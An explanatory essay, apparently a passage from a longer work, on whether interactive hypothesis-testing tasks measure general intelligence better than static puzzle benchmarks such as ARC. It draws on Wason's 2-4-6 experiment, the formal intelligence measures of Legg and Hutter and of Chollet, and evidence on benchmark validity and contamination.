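# Hypothesis Testing and Revision as a Measure of General Intelligence, Compared with Puzzle Benchmarks

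## Two ways to test a mind: puzzles and experiments

Researchers usually measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system by counting how many problems it gets right in a set with known answers. Some of them doubt that this count can measure general intelligence. They think the mark of general intelligence is the ability to form an idea of how something unfamiliar works, look for evidence that would show the idea to be wrong, and change the idea if they find it. They would rather watch a system do this than rely on its score on a fixed set of puzzles. How to test general intelligence became a pressing question in 2026, when AI systems passed the best-known puzzle tests and then an interactive test that its makers intended to be harder.

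### Benchmarks, AGI and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they test every system the same way, other teams can repeat them, and they are cheap to run many times. One of his examples is the ImageNet competition, in which teams built programs to recognise what photographs show. He also warns that teams trying to raise a single score tend to take shortcuts on everything it doesn't measure, and can end up with a program that wins the competition but is no use on the real problem.

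Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) lists alongside those of rival companies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI's thinking to be at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, long-term memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent in 2025. Inferring an unstated rule from feedback is only one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that was very bad at it would lose little. Anyone who wants to judge intelligence by experiment would give it far more weight.

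Public claims about AGI often come without a definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

Many of the newer tests need a system that can act, but a language model on its own only takes in text or images and produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The software around the model, called its harness, feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A score on such a test therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can matter a great deal. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that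 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 with a simple harness on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated rules, and 100 with harnesses that people had helped to design. By contrast, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested agents in eight scientific domains and found that the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. But they compared just two harnesses, both common general-purpose ones, so their result does not rule out large gains from a specialised harness.

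### A grid puzzle

In the same 2019 paper, Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a benchmark of 1,000 visual puzzles somewhat like those in a classic IQ test. In each puzzle, the solver sees an average of 3.3 pairs of grids. Each grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 squares, in up to ten colours. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and the same hidden rule turns input into output in every pair. The solver then gets a new input grid and must construct its output, including the height and width, with every square correct. The solver has three attempts and learns after each only whether it was correct. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved.

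In one of Chollet's puzzles, the input contains several small objects and the output contains just one of them. A solver looking at the first pair might guess that the rule is "keep the largest object". If the second pair contradicts that, the solver needs another rule, and the right one is "keep the object that appears most often". In other puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one, or a diagonal line grows across the grid and rebounds from a red obstacle. The puzzles don't require schooling, because Chollet restricted them to knowledge he thinks is innate or nearly so, such as the idea of an object, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry. He found that people could solve most of them on the first try without practice.

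This is a static puzzle, meaning that the solver receives all the evidence at once and gives one answer. Solving it still involves hypotheses. A hypothesis is a proposed rule or explanation that predicts what an observer will see, such as "keep the largest object." The solver checks this rule against the pairs and may well discard it, but cannot get another pair to settle a doubt.

Chollet listed the limited room for testing hypotheses among the weaknesses of his own benchmark. He wrote that people often solve real-world problems interactively, by forming hypotheses and testing them in turn, whereas his benchmark allowed only three attempts, with a yes or no after each. He suggested letting the solver request new inputs at will, propose answers and receive feedback until it was reliably right, with a score that depended on how much feedback it needed. A program would still generate the inputs,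 so the solver could ask for more evidence but could not choose what kind.

### The 2-4-6 task

Nearly sixty years earlier, Peter Wason, a psychologist in London, had devised a problem in which the solver supplies all the evidence except the first item. In the experiment reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he said whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, he told them so and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or had spent 45 minutes.

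The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six students announced it at their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced anything. Of the 22, ten gave the correct rule at their second announcement, three made no second announcement, and nine went on to announce at least one more wrong rule. Wason compared what the students had done before they first committed themselves:

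| Before the first announcement (averages) | First rule correct (6 students) | First rule wrong (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Number triples proposed | 8.0 | 3.68 |
| Triples that conflicted with the student's stated reasons, for each one that agreed | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| Share of triples that drew a "no" | 21% | 4% |

The students who went wrong had asked for less than half as much evidence as the others, and they expected nearly all of it to support their guesses. At least one announced a rule after a single triple.

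The structure of the problem helps explain their confidence. Any three numbers that go up in twos also go up, so a student who believes the rule is "up in twos" and proposes only triples that fit it will hear "yes" every time, however many she tries. One 19-year-old tried 1-3-5, then 16-18-20, then 99-101-103. She wrote that she had picked the second triple to be less simple and the third to try odd numbers. She then announced that the rule was a progression of two, because "these numbers can hardly have any other connection, unless it is very remote". She had varied the size of the numbers and whether they were odd or even, but she had never varied the step of two, which was the part of her hypothesis that was wrong. She eventually gave up after 45 minutes.

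To get out of the trap, a student has to propose a triple that breaks the favoured rule. If 2-6-8 gets a "yes", "up in twos" is wrong. A "no" may not refute the rule. For example, 6-4-2 gets a "no", but "up in twos" predicts that too. One of the six successful students, a 25-year-old in her third year, started from much the same idea as the others, "even numbers increasing in two's". She tried 2-6-10, which showed that the step need not be two, and 6-4-2, which showed that direction mattered. With 2-6-8 and 8-54-98 she found that the steps need not be equal, and with 1-17-23 that the numbers need not be even. She announced "ascending numbers" after nine minutes.

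Wason thought it unlikely that the others had simply wanted to leave, since they seemed highly motivated and were surprised to hear that they were wrong. He took more seriously the possibility that they had assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6. He suggested that familiarity with number-series questions, which are supposed to have one right continuation, might have misled them. If so, habits that work well in static puzzles did harm here. The assumption could explain the ten students who recovered after one mistake, but hardly the nine who kept announcing wrong rules after learning that more than one rule could fit. After more than half of all rejections, the next triple a student proposed still obeyed the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing that they had changed it.

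These figures do not measure how often people reason badly in general. The sample was small, and Wason had picked the example and the rule so that anyone who relied on confirming evidence alone would almost certainly go wrong. Near the end of his paper, he also distinguished the capacity to reason this way from the readiness to do it, and presumed that the readiness depends on "other factors besides intelligence", including a willingness to put up with being wrong. That makes it harder to use such tasks as a test of intelligence.

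### What the second task adds

The 2-4-6 rule is simpler than the rules of many ARC puzzles. Yet most of Wason's students missed it at first, while most people solve most ARC puzzles on the first try, so the difficulty of Wason's task must come from something other than the complexity of its rule.

Part of the difference is who chooses the evidence. The designer of an ARC puzzle picks the example pairs and can pick ones that make the rule obvious. Wason's students got feedback only on the triples they proposed, and if they chose poorly, they learned little. Wason compared proposing a triple to doing an experiment, and the comparison fits well enough, because an experiment is an action someone chooses at least partly for what its result will reveal.

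In an experiment, the solver also has to decide when there is enough evidence. This question hardly arises with an ARC puzzle, because the solver can't get more pairs than the puzzle provides. Wason made this point about earlier studies of concept learning, in which participants saw every possible example and could be sure nothing was missing, whereas his own students could always have asked for another triple.

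People give up favoured ideas in ARC puzzles as well as in experiments, so here the two tasks differ in degree. In the grid puzzle, the contradiction is already visible, while a student who believed in "up in twos" had to look for it after a run of encouraging answers. Revision is a change in a hypothesis, or in one's confidence in it, because of evidence. The experimental cycle consists of repeatedly forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, observing the result and revising.

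An interactive environment is a task in which the solver must act to get evidence, and those actions change what the solver sees. Interactive environments can also be benchmarks if someone fixes the set of tasks and the scoring rule, so the disagreement is mostly about what a benchmark should contain. ARC's first two versions tested static reasoning, but according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its makers designed the third to test interactive reasoning, including exploration and the discovery of goals.

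### An early program that tested hypotheses

The idea of automating parts of this cycle is nearly as old as Wason's experiment. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted to study how scientists arrive at hypotheses, instead of the puzzles and games that other AI researchers were using, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg offered him a problem from chemistry. *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* (Lederberg) explains that ethanol and methyl ether contain the same atoms and have the same mass, but break into different fragments inside a mass spectrometer, so chemists can tell them apart by the pattern of fragments, called the spectrum. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes how the program used these patterns. It drew constraints from the spectrum, listed every molecular structure that satisfied them, predicted the spectrum each candidate would produce, and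 eliminated those whose predictions failed to match the laboratory's result. DENDRAL proposed and rejected hypotheses, but chemists still ran the spectrometer, supplied the data and, for the most part, chose the experiments.

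## The argument for judging intelligence by experiment

DENDRAL tested hypotheses, but only about the structure of molecules, so testing hypotheses can't be enough on its own to make a system generally intelligent. Anyone who wants to judge general intelligence by experiment first has to say what makes an intelligence general. No single author sets out the whole argument, but put together from several writers it goes like this:

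1. General intelligence is the capacity to cope with what one has not prepared for, not a stock of skills.
2. Coping with the unfamiliar requires forming hypotheses, seeking evidence and revising the hypotheses.
3. A static puzzle supplies the evidence, the question and the form of the answer, so it tests only part of this.
4. Developers can prepare a system for a fixed test.
5. So a test of the whole experimental cycle is better evidence of general intelligence than a static puzzle is.

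Two mathematical definitions of intelligence lie behind premise 1, though they don't support it equally well.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a range of psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula. In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is not told what kind of environment it is in or what earns reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, the player has to notice this from the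 results and guess differently.

The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

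The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments the most weight in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

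Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do extremely well in the chess environment. But chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything in other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score lower than a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and left building a practical test to later work.

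### Chollet's measure

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. His own definition compares the skill a system acquires with what it needed to acquire it. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill at each task, the formula is:

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- Avg is an average over a chosen range of tasks.
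- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the tester puts on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that gets there only some of the time scores lower.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that did perfectly in training would also do well enough afterwards. It is close to 1 if that program and the system's initial knowledge are hardly any help.
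- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E is experience, the relevant and new information it received during training, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reliably solve a task with a GD of 0.8, and both started with a P of 0.2. If one needed an E of 0.2 and the other an E of 0.6, the first has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on that task. A system whose developers had programmed in the solution would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

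Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. He concludes that a system which always chooses the simplest program consistent with its data will cope only where the future resembles the past. This is in some tension with Legg and Hutter's emphasis on simplicity, though they apply it to models of the environment and he applies it to programs for acting in one.

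### Why neither formula mentions hypotheses

A system can't do well on either measure without learning in new environments. Legg and Hutter's agent starts each environment without knowing which one it is in, and a system gets almost no credit under Chollet's ratio for what it could already do at the start. But neither formula has a term for hypotheses or experiments. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, and they don't try to list them all because a machine might have some that people lack. Chollet treats a learner's strategies as part of the black box he wants to measure.

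Hypotheses do appear in Legg and Hutter's reasoning. They justify the preference for simple environments by pointing out that an agent's observations always fit many hypotheses, so it needs some other basis for choosing among them. They also describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that would achieve the highest possible Υ. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. This looks much like ideal hypothesis testing and is probably the best formal support for premise 2. But no computer could run AIXI, and its use of hypotheses doesn't show that a limited agent has to use them too.

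Neither formula gives direct credit for choosing experiments well, so anyone who cares about that skill will have to measure it separately. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer trails by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Exploring raises the total only if there is enough time to use what it reveals. In Chollet's formula, an action that teaches nothing adds nothing to E, so a system could waste a thousand actions and still score the same as one that tried the right thing first, as long as both learned the same things in the end.

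### Is premise 1 true?

One alternative view is that intelligence is just a large enough stock of skills. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in people. If a machine can do all of those tasks, how it acquired the ability may seem not to matter. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is known in advance and is all that anyone wants done, but he thinks skill is a misleading sign of anything broader. A person who plays chess well had to learn how, probably using abilities that would help them learn other things, whereas a chess program may contain only what its programmers learned.

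The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that if such a table performed well across a wide range of environments, they would call it intelligent, and "simply do not care" how it worked. So they accept only the half of premise 1 that requires breadth, and they don't mind if all of that breadth comes from preparation. The table would score close to zero on Chollet's measure.

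This disagreement matters more for tests than for definitions. Nobody could build a table that covered every environment a computer can simulate, so in practice anything that did well across them would have to learn. But a benchmark may have only a few hundred items, and a system could do well on it by looking up the answers in a stored table. Premise 1 therefore needs Chollet's version when it is used to judge test scores.

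A harder objection is that nobody can handle a completely unfamiliar problem. Learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and Chollet thinks people learn efficiently because they are born with useful ones, such as the expectation that objects persist. If he is right, "what one has not prepared for" can only mean "what one has not specifically prepared for", and the tester has to decide which assumptions to allow.

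Legg and Hutter try to avoid drawing that line by including every environment, but their weights bring the problem back. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Bennett (2025) argues in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that the choice of reference computer can make any software agent come out as optimal. Legg and Hutter had noted that changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable computers. But because K is an exponent, a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents.

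Chollet gives up on a universal scale. He would compare systems only on tasks that people can learn, and only if the systems start with roughly the same knowledge. This makes premise 1 usable but limits it to human-like general intelligence.

Premise 1 is also partly a choice of definition. Many psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, and regard both as intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also include knowledge in their definition of AGI. Chollet says that he wants his own definition to be useful and that it isn't the "one true" one. Premise 1 suits someone who wants to know how a system will handle situations its developers didn't foresee. An employer with a fixed list of tasks might reasonably prefer a different definition.

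### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who connect intelligence with experiment make different claims. Some think general intelligence is experimenting, or something close to it. Others think experimenting is the best sign of general intelligence, and still others think it is one of the things a good test should include.

The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to making the strongest claim. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, which means guessing at explanations and then looking for what is wrong with them. He calls this "human-level intelligence". One of his examples is an early human watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling. To imitate this usefully, the watcher has to guess what each action is for, and most first guesses will be wrong.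 Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, which adjusts confidence in hypotheses as evidence arrives, can't account for this because it only chooses among hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. AIXI avoids this problem only because it starts with every computable hypothesis. In an earlier essay, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch says that the ability to create new explanations sets people, and any future AGI, apart from everything else.

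However, criticism is broader than experiment. Deutsch's list of things the human brain can understand includes why there are infinitely many prime numbers, which people can work out without an experiment. He is also skeptical of tests. An AGI, he writes, would have "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output, and it could refuse to show what it can do. He expects that testing a system while trying to create an AGI would risk being counterproductive. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would find a solution to quantum gravity convincing if the system could also explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. So Deutsch, who has the strongest view of what intelligence is, would probably reject conclusion 5 as a basis for a benchmark.

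The middle claim is harder to attribute to anyone. Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" can plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring against acting on what it knows. This makes experiment a requirement for AGI, but Bennett doesn't argue that it is the best evidence of AGI. Bennett's definition also requires generality. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines an AI scientist by a similar list of abilities, from generating hypotheses to revising them, but a system could meet that definition in a single field. Legg and Hutter make the comparison with static tests that Bennett leaves out. They criticise an earlier test for machines, made up of letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, because the solver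 only has to continue a pattern. They say that success in the real world takes more than an "insightful spectator". They prefer tests in which the solver acts and learns, whether or not it does anything a scientist would recognise as an experiment.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the most modest claim and the most practical proposal. The group, which includes Chollet, wants to test AI systems on games whose rules, objects or goals are hidden at first or change during play. A player has to build a world model, an understanding of how the game works that it can use to predict and plan. The researchers expect hypothesis-driven exploration to be critical for building one with little experience. But they would also include games that come with instructions or demonstrations, and games in which the player has to work out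 what other players want, so experiment is one of several ways of learning that the tests would cover. They also concede that a system with no world model might adapt surprisingly well by generalising from very varied training, and they call the question open.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises alone do not show that passing an experimental test is better evidence of general intelligence than passing static puzzles. Premises 1 and 2 make the experimental cycle necessary for general intelligence, but not sufficient. How much a pass should count depends on how much more often generally intelligent systems pass than other systems do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of generally intelligent systems would pass either kind of test. Of the other systems, 60 per cent would pass the static puzzles, because their developers had trained them on similar ones, and 20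 per cent would pass the experimental test. Passing the puzzles then multiplies the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 1.5, and passing the experimental test multiplies them by 4.5. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to expect the 90 per cent figure but not the 20 per cent figure. If developers can train systems for the experimental test as well, that figure might also be 60 per cent, and the experimental test would then be no better than the puzzles as evidence.

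Premise 4 therefore applies to both kinds of test. Ying and colleagues say that a game's novelty wears off as systems gain experience with it, and they want a process that keeps generating new games instead of a fixed set. There is already evidence of this problem in Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026). *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* reports saturation on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the best systems score too high on those games to be told apart.

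Premise 3 also has a gap, because a test can cover only part of an ability and still be a good guide to the whole. Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that continues a pattern, are entirely static. Yet Legg and Hutter note that psychologists consider them among the best measures of the general factor that links people's results on different mental tests. They add that interactive testing of people costs more and leaves more room for the tester's bias, although a computer could be the tester when the subject is a machine. Chollet's point about chess is a fair reply to the example of Raven's matrices, because a link that holds among people may not hold among machines. But defenders of interactive tests would then also have to show that systems which do well in games with hidden rules do well at other unfamiliar things.

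There is some evidence that exploring draws on abilities that static puzzles don't test. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let 517 people and five leading models of the time explore small grid worlds, then tested what they had learned. The people did substantially better, which the researchers attributed to differences in exploration and in updating beliefs.

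With two added assumptions, the argument shows that an interactive test is better evidence of general intelligence than a static test, and that a good set of tests should include one. The first assumption is that the interactive test is new to the system and its developers. The second is that it measures the cycle of hypothesis testing and revision about as reliably as the puzzles measure their part of that cycle. The argument doesn't show that the interactive test is the best possible evidence, or that intelligence consists of experimenting.

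Even this weaker version depends on premise 2, which fits poorly with the recordings that Liu and colleagues made of 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3. Both the people and the AI agents often tested hypotheses, but the people more often explored an unfamiliar situation without any concrete hypothesis.

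## What a fixed puzzle score shows and what it leaves open

The case for testing AI systems by experiment depends partly on the complaints that static puzzles cover only part of the experimental cycle and that developers can prepare for them. Both are doubts about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers can't check a personality test by observing personality directly.

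*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found that 78 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but considered nearly half of those definitions contested. About 53 per cent came with some evidence of validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

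A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never checked. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For a pair of benchmarks, one ability rating per model predicted this about as well as two, even when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge.

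The reasoning benchmarks may mostly reward knowledge, or a single general ability may raise all the scores, like the general factor in human test results. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for such a factor. If it exists, their result is more favourable to benchmarks than it looks, because even a mislabelled test would measure something general.

### Contamination

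Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had trained on some of the old ones or similar ones. This can happen without any cheating by developers, because models train on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people copy and discuss popular benchmarks.

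ARC seems to have had the same problem. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses for ARC puzzles, noted that many models do much worse on puzzles the organisers have held back than on the public ones. This gap is only indirect evidence, since the held-back puzzles might be harder.

Keeping some items secret is the usual defence against memorised answers, and it is a good one. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC, has 120 fully private puzzles for the final scoring of contest entries and another 120 "semi-private" puzzles. The semi-private puzzles are less secure because the organisers have to send them to a company's servers to test its models.

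Contamination also matters less when people make modest claims about a score. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they want more care when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also reach the right answer by a rule the test's makers never intended, even if it has never seen the question. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may have failed to notice that the passage gives no answer. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise this score by improving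 a model's reasoning without reducing its prejudice.

The closest evidence for grid puzzles comes from *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which gave models ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. When the puzzles came as text, some models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but even the best models' rules often relied on surface features that happened to fit, so the grid scores overstated their grasp of the concepts. When the puzzles came as images, models often described the right rule but failed to apply it, so the scores made them look worse than they were. This method is limited because the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

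A rule that fits by accident should eventually fail on a new input. ARC's all-or-nothing marking makes a wrong rule less likely to pass. A designer who suspects a shortcut can add a test input on which it gives the wrong grid, but this works only for shortcuts the designer has thought of. A shortcut that keeps succeeding on new puzzles is also harder to dismiss, because at some point it becomes a different but valid rule.

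### Practice with the format

Part of a test score reflects skill at that kind of test. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests that used three scoring formats: multiple choice, an exact match to a short answer, and grading by another language model. Using the same format predicted similar rankings of models about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Most of the effect of format came from benchmarks graded by a language model, and multiple choice and exact matching were harder to tell apart.

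Developers can tailor a system to a puzzle format. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, used a lot of computer-generated training data. Poetiq left the model unchanged and improved the harness, the software that has the model propose a solution, check it against the example pairs and try again. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The organisers describe harnesses like this as specific to their domain, so the extra 23 points may be weak evidence of how the same model would do in other domains.

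Poetiq could reply that its harness runs something like part of the experimental cycle, with the example pairs serving as results, and that it also helped a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For ordinary benchmarks, Bean and colleagues suggest testing a model's handling of the format separately and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a reasoning failure. Neither answer removes the advantage of practice, but if every team practises, the comparison between them is still reasonably fair.

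### Affirming the consequent

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist who has long worked on AI, makes a more general objection in *Some Things to Know about Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. The faulty argument goes like this:

1. If a system reasons, it will score well.
2. This system scores well.
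3. So this system reasons.

This argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something other than reasoning may produce the score.

Chess shows that a machine can excel at a task without the general abilities of the people who excel at it. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a sensible guess, because every good chess player then was a person who could do many other things, but it wrongly assumed that there was no other way to play chess well. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its engineers had tuned for chess.

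Very different methods can also reach a respectable ARC score. CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from scratch on each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of it. It solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a method that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example pairs, and it scores 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Even two versions of one model can use very different amounts of reasoning. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before solving it, and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000.

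It is debatable whether these routes are something other than reasoning. Case and Danger describe their program as doing symbolic reasoning and regard its score as a sign of some fluid intelligence. Roitblat's point holds either way, but using it against a particular system requires some account of what reasoning is and what the system did instead.

The objection is also weaker than it looks, because most scientific evidence has the same form. When a theory's prediction comes true, scientists become more confident in the theory without having proved it. Similarly, a high puzzle score or a pass on an interactive test is good evidence of reasoning only if the tester has ruled out most other ways to achieve it.

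### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon's later distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems helps explain why chess was such a poor guide. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he called a problem well structured if, among other things, there is a definite way to check any proposed solution and the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and the legal steps between them. Choosing a move in a given chess position comes close to meeting these conditions. Designing a house falls well short, because the clients can't list everything they want in advance, and they and the architect will discover new requirements when they see the first drawings.

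Roitblat argues that by the time a model is given a benchmark problem, people have already decided what the question is, what form the answer takes and how to mark it. In his view, that is most of the work, and the machine only has to do some comparatively simple computation. A high score then shows that a system can solve problems that people have structured for it. It doesn't show whether the system could have turned a vague difficulty into a solvable problem by itself, which is a large part of what scientists do.

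ARC puzzles fall in between. The answer format and scoring are fixed, but the solver isn't given a list of possible rules, so it has to work out whether to look for objects, counts, symmetries or something else. Interactive games with no stated goal, like those in ARC-AGI-3, give the solver even less structure.

Simon would probably have disagreed with Roitblat's conclusion. He thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and that a solver could deal with an ill-structured problem by turning it into a series of well-structured ones. He saw no reason to think machines would need new techniques to do this. Roitblat argues that they will, because available methods can't solve some problems at all, such as insight problems, in which the solver first has to see the situation differently. Benchmarks can't easily settle this disagreement, since giving an ill-structured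 problem a fixed scoring rule usually means structuring it first.

### How AI systems passed ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The history of ARC is a useful test of these criticisms because its makers tried hard to prevent preparation and then published evidence that they had partly failed. Two people who attempted the first version's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. AI systems did badly for years after Chollet released that version in 2019, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. That year Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest with more than $1 million in prizes and a target of 85 per cent. Nobody reached the target, and in December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

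Later that month o3, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored 87.5 per cent. It used far more computing than the contest allowed, so the organisers were right about what contestants could do. But they treated a run of low scores as a sign of how far away the ability was, which is the opposite weakness to the one Roitblat describes.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and more complicated rules. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two members of the public with no training solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

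| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | OpenAI's o3, with very heavy computing | 87.5% |
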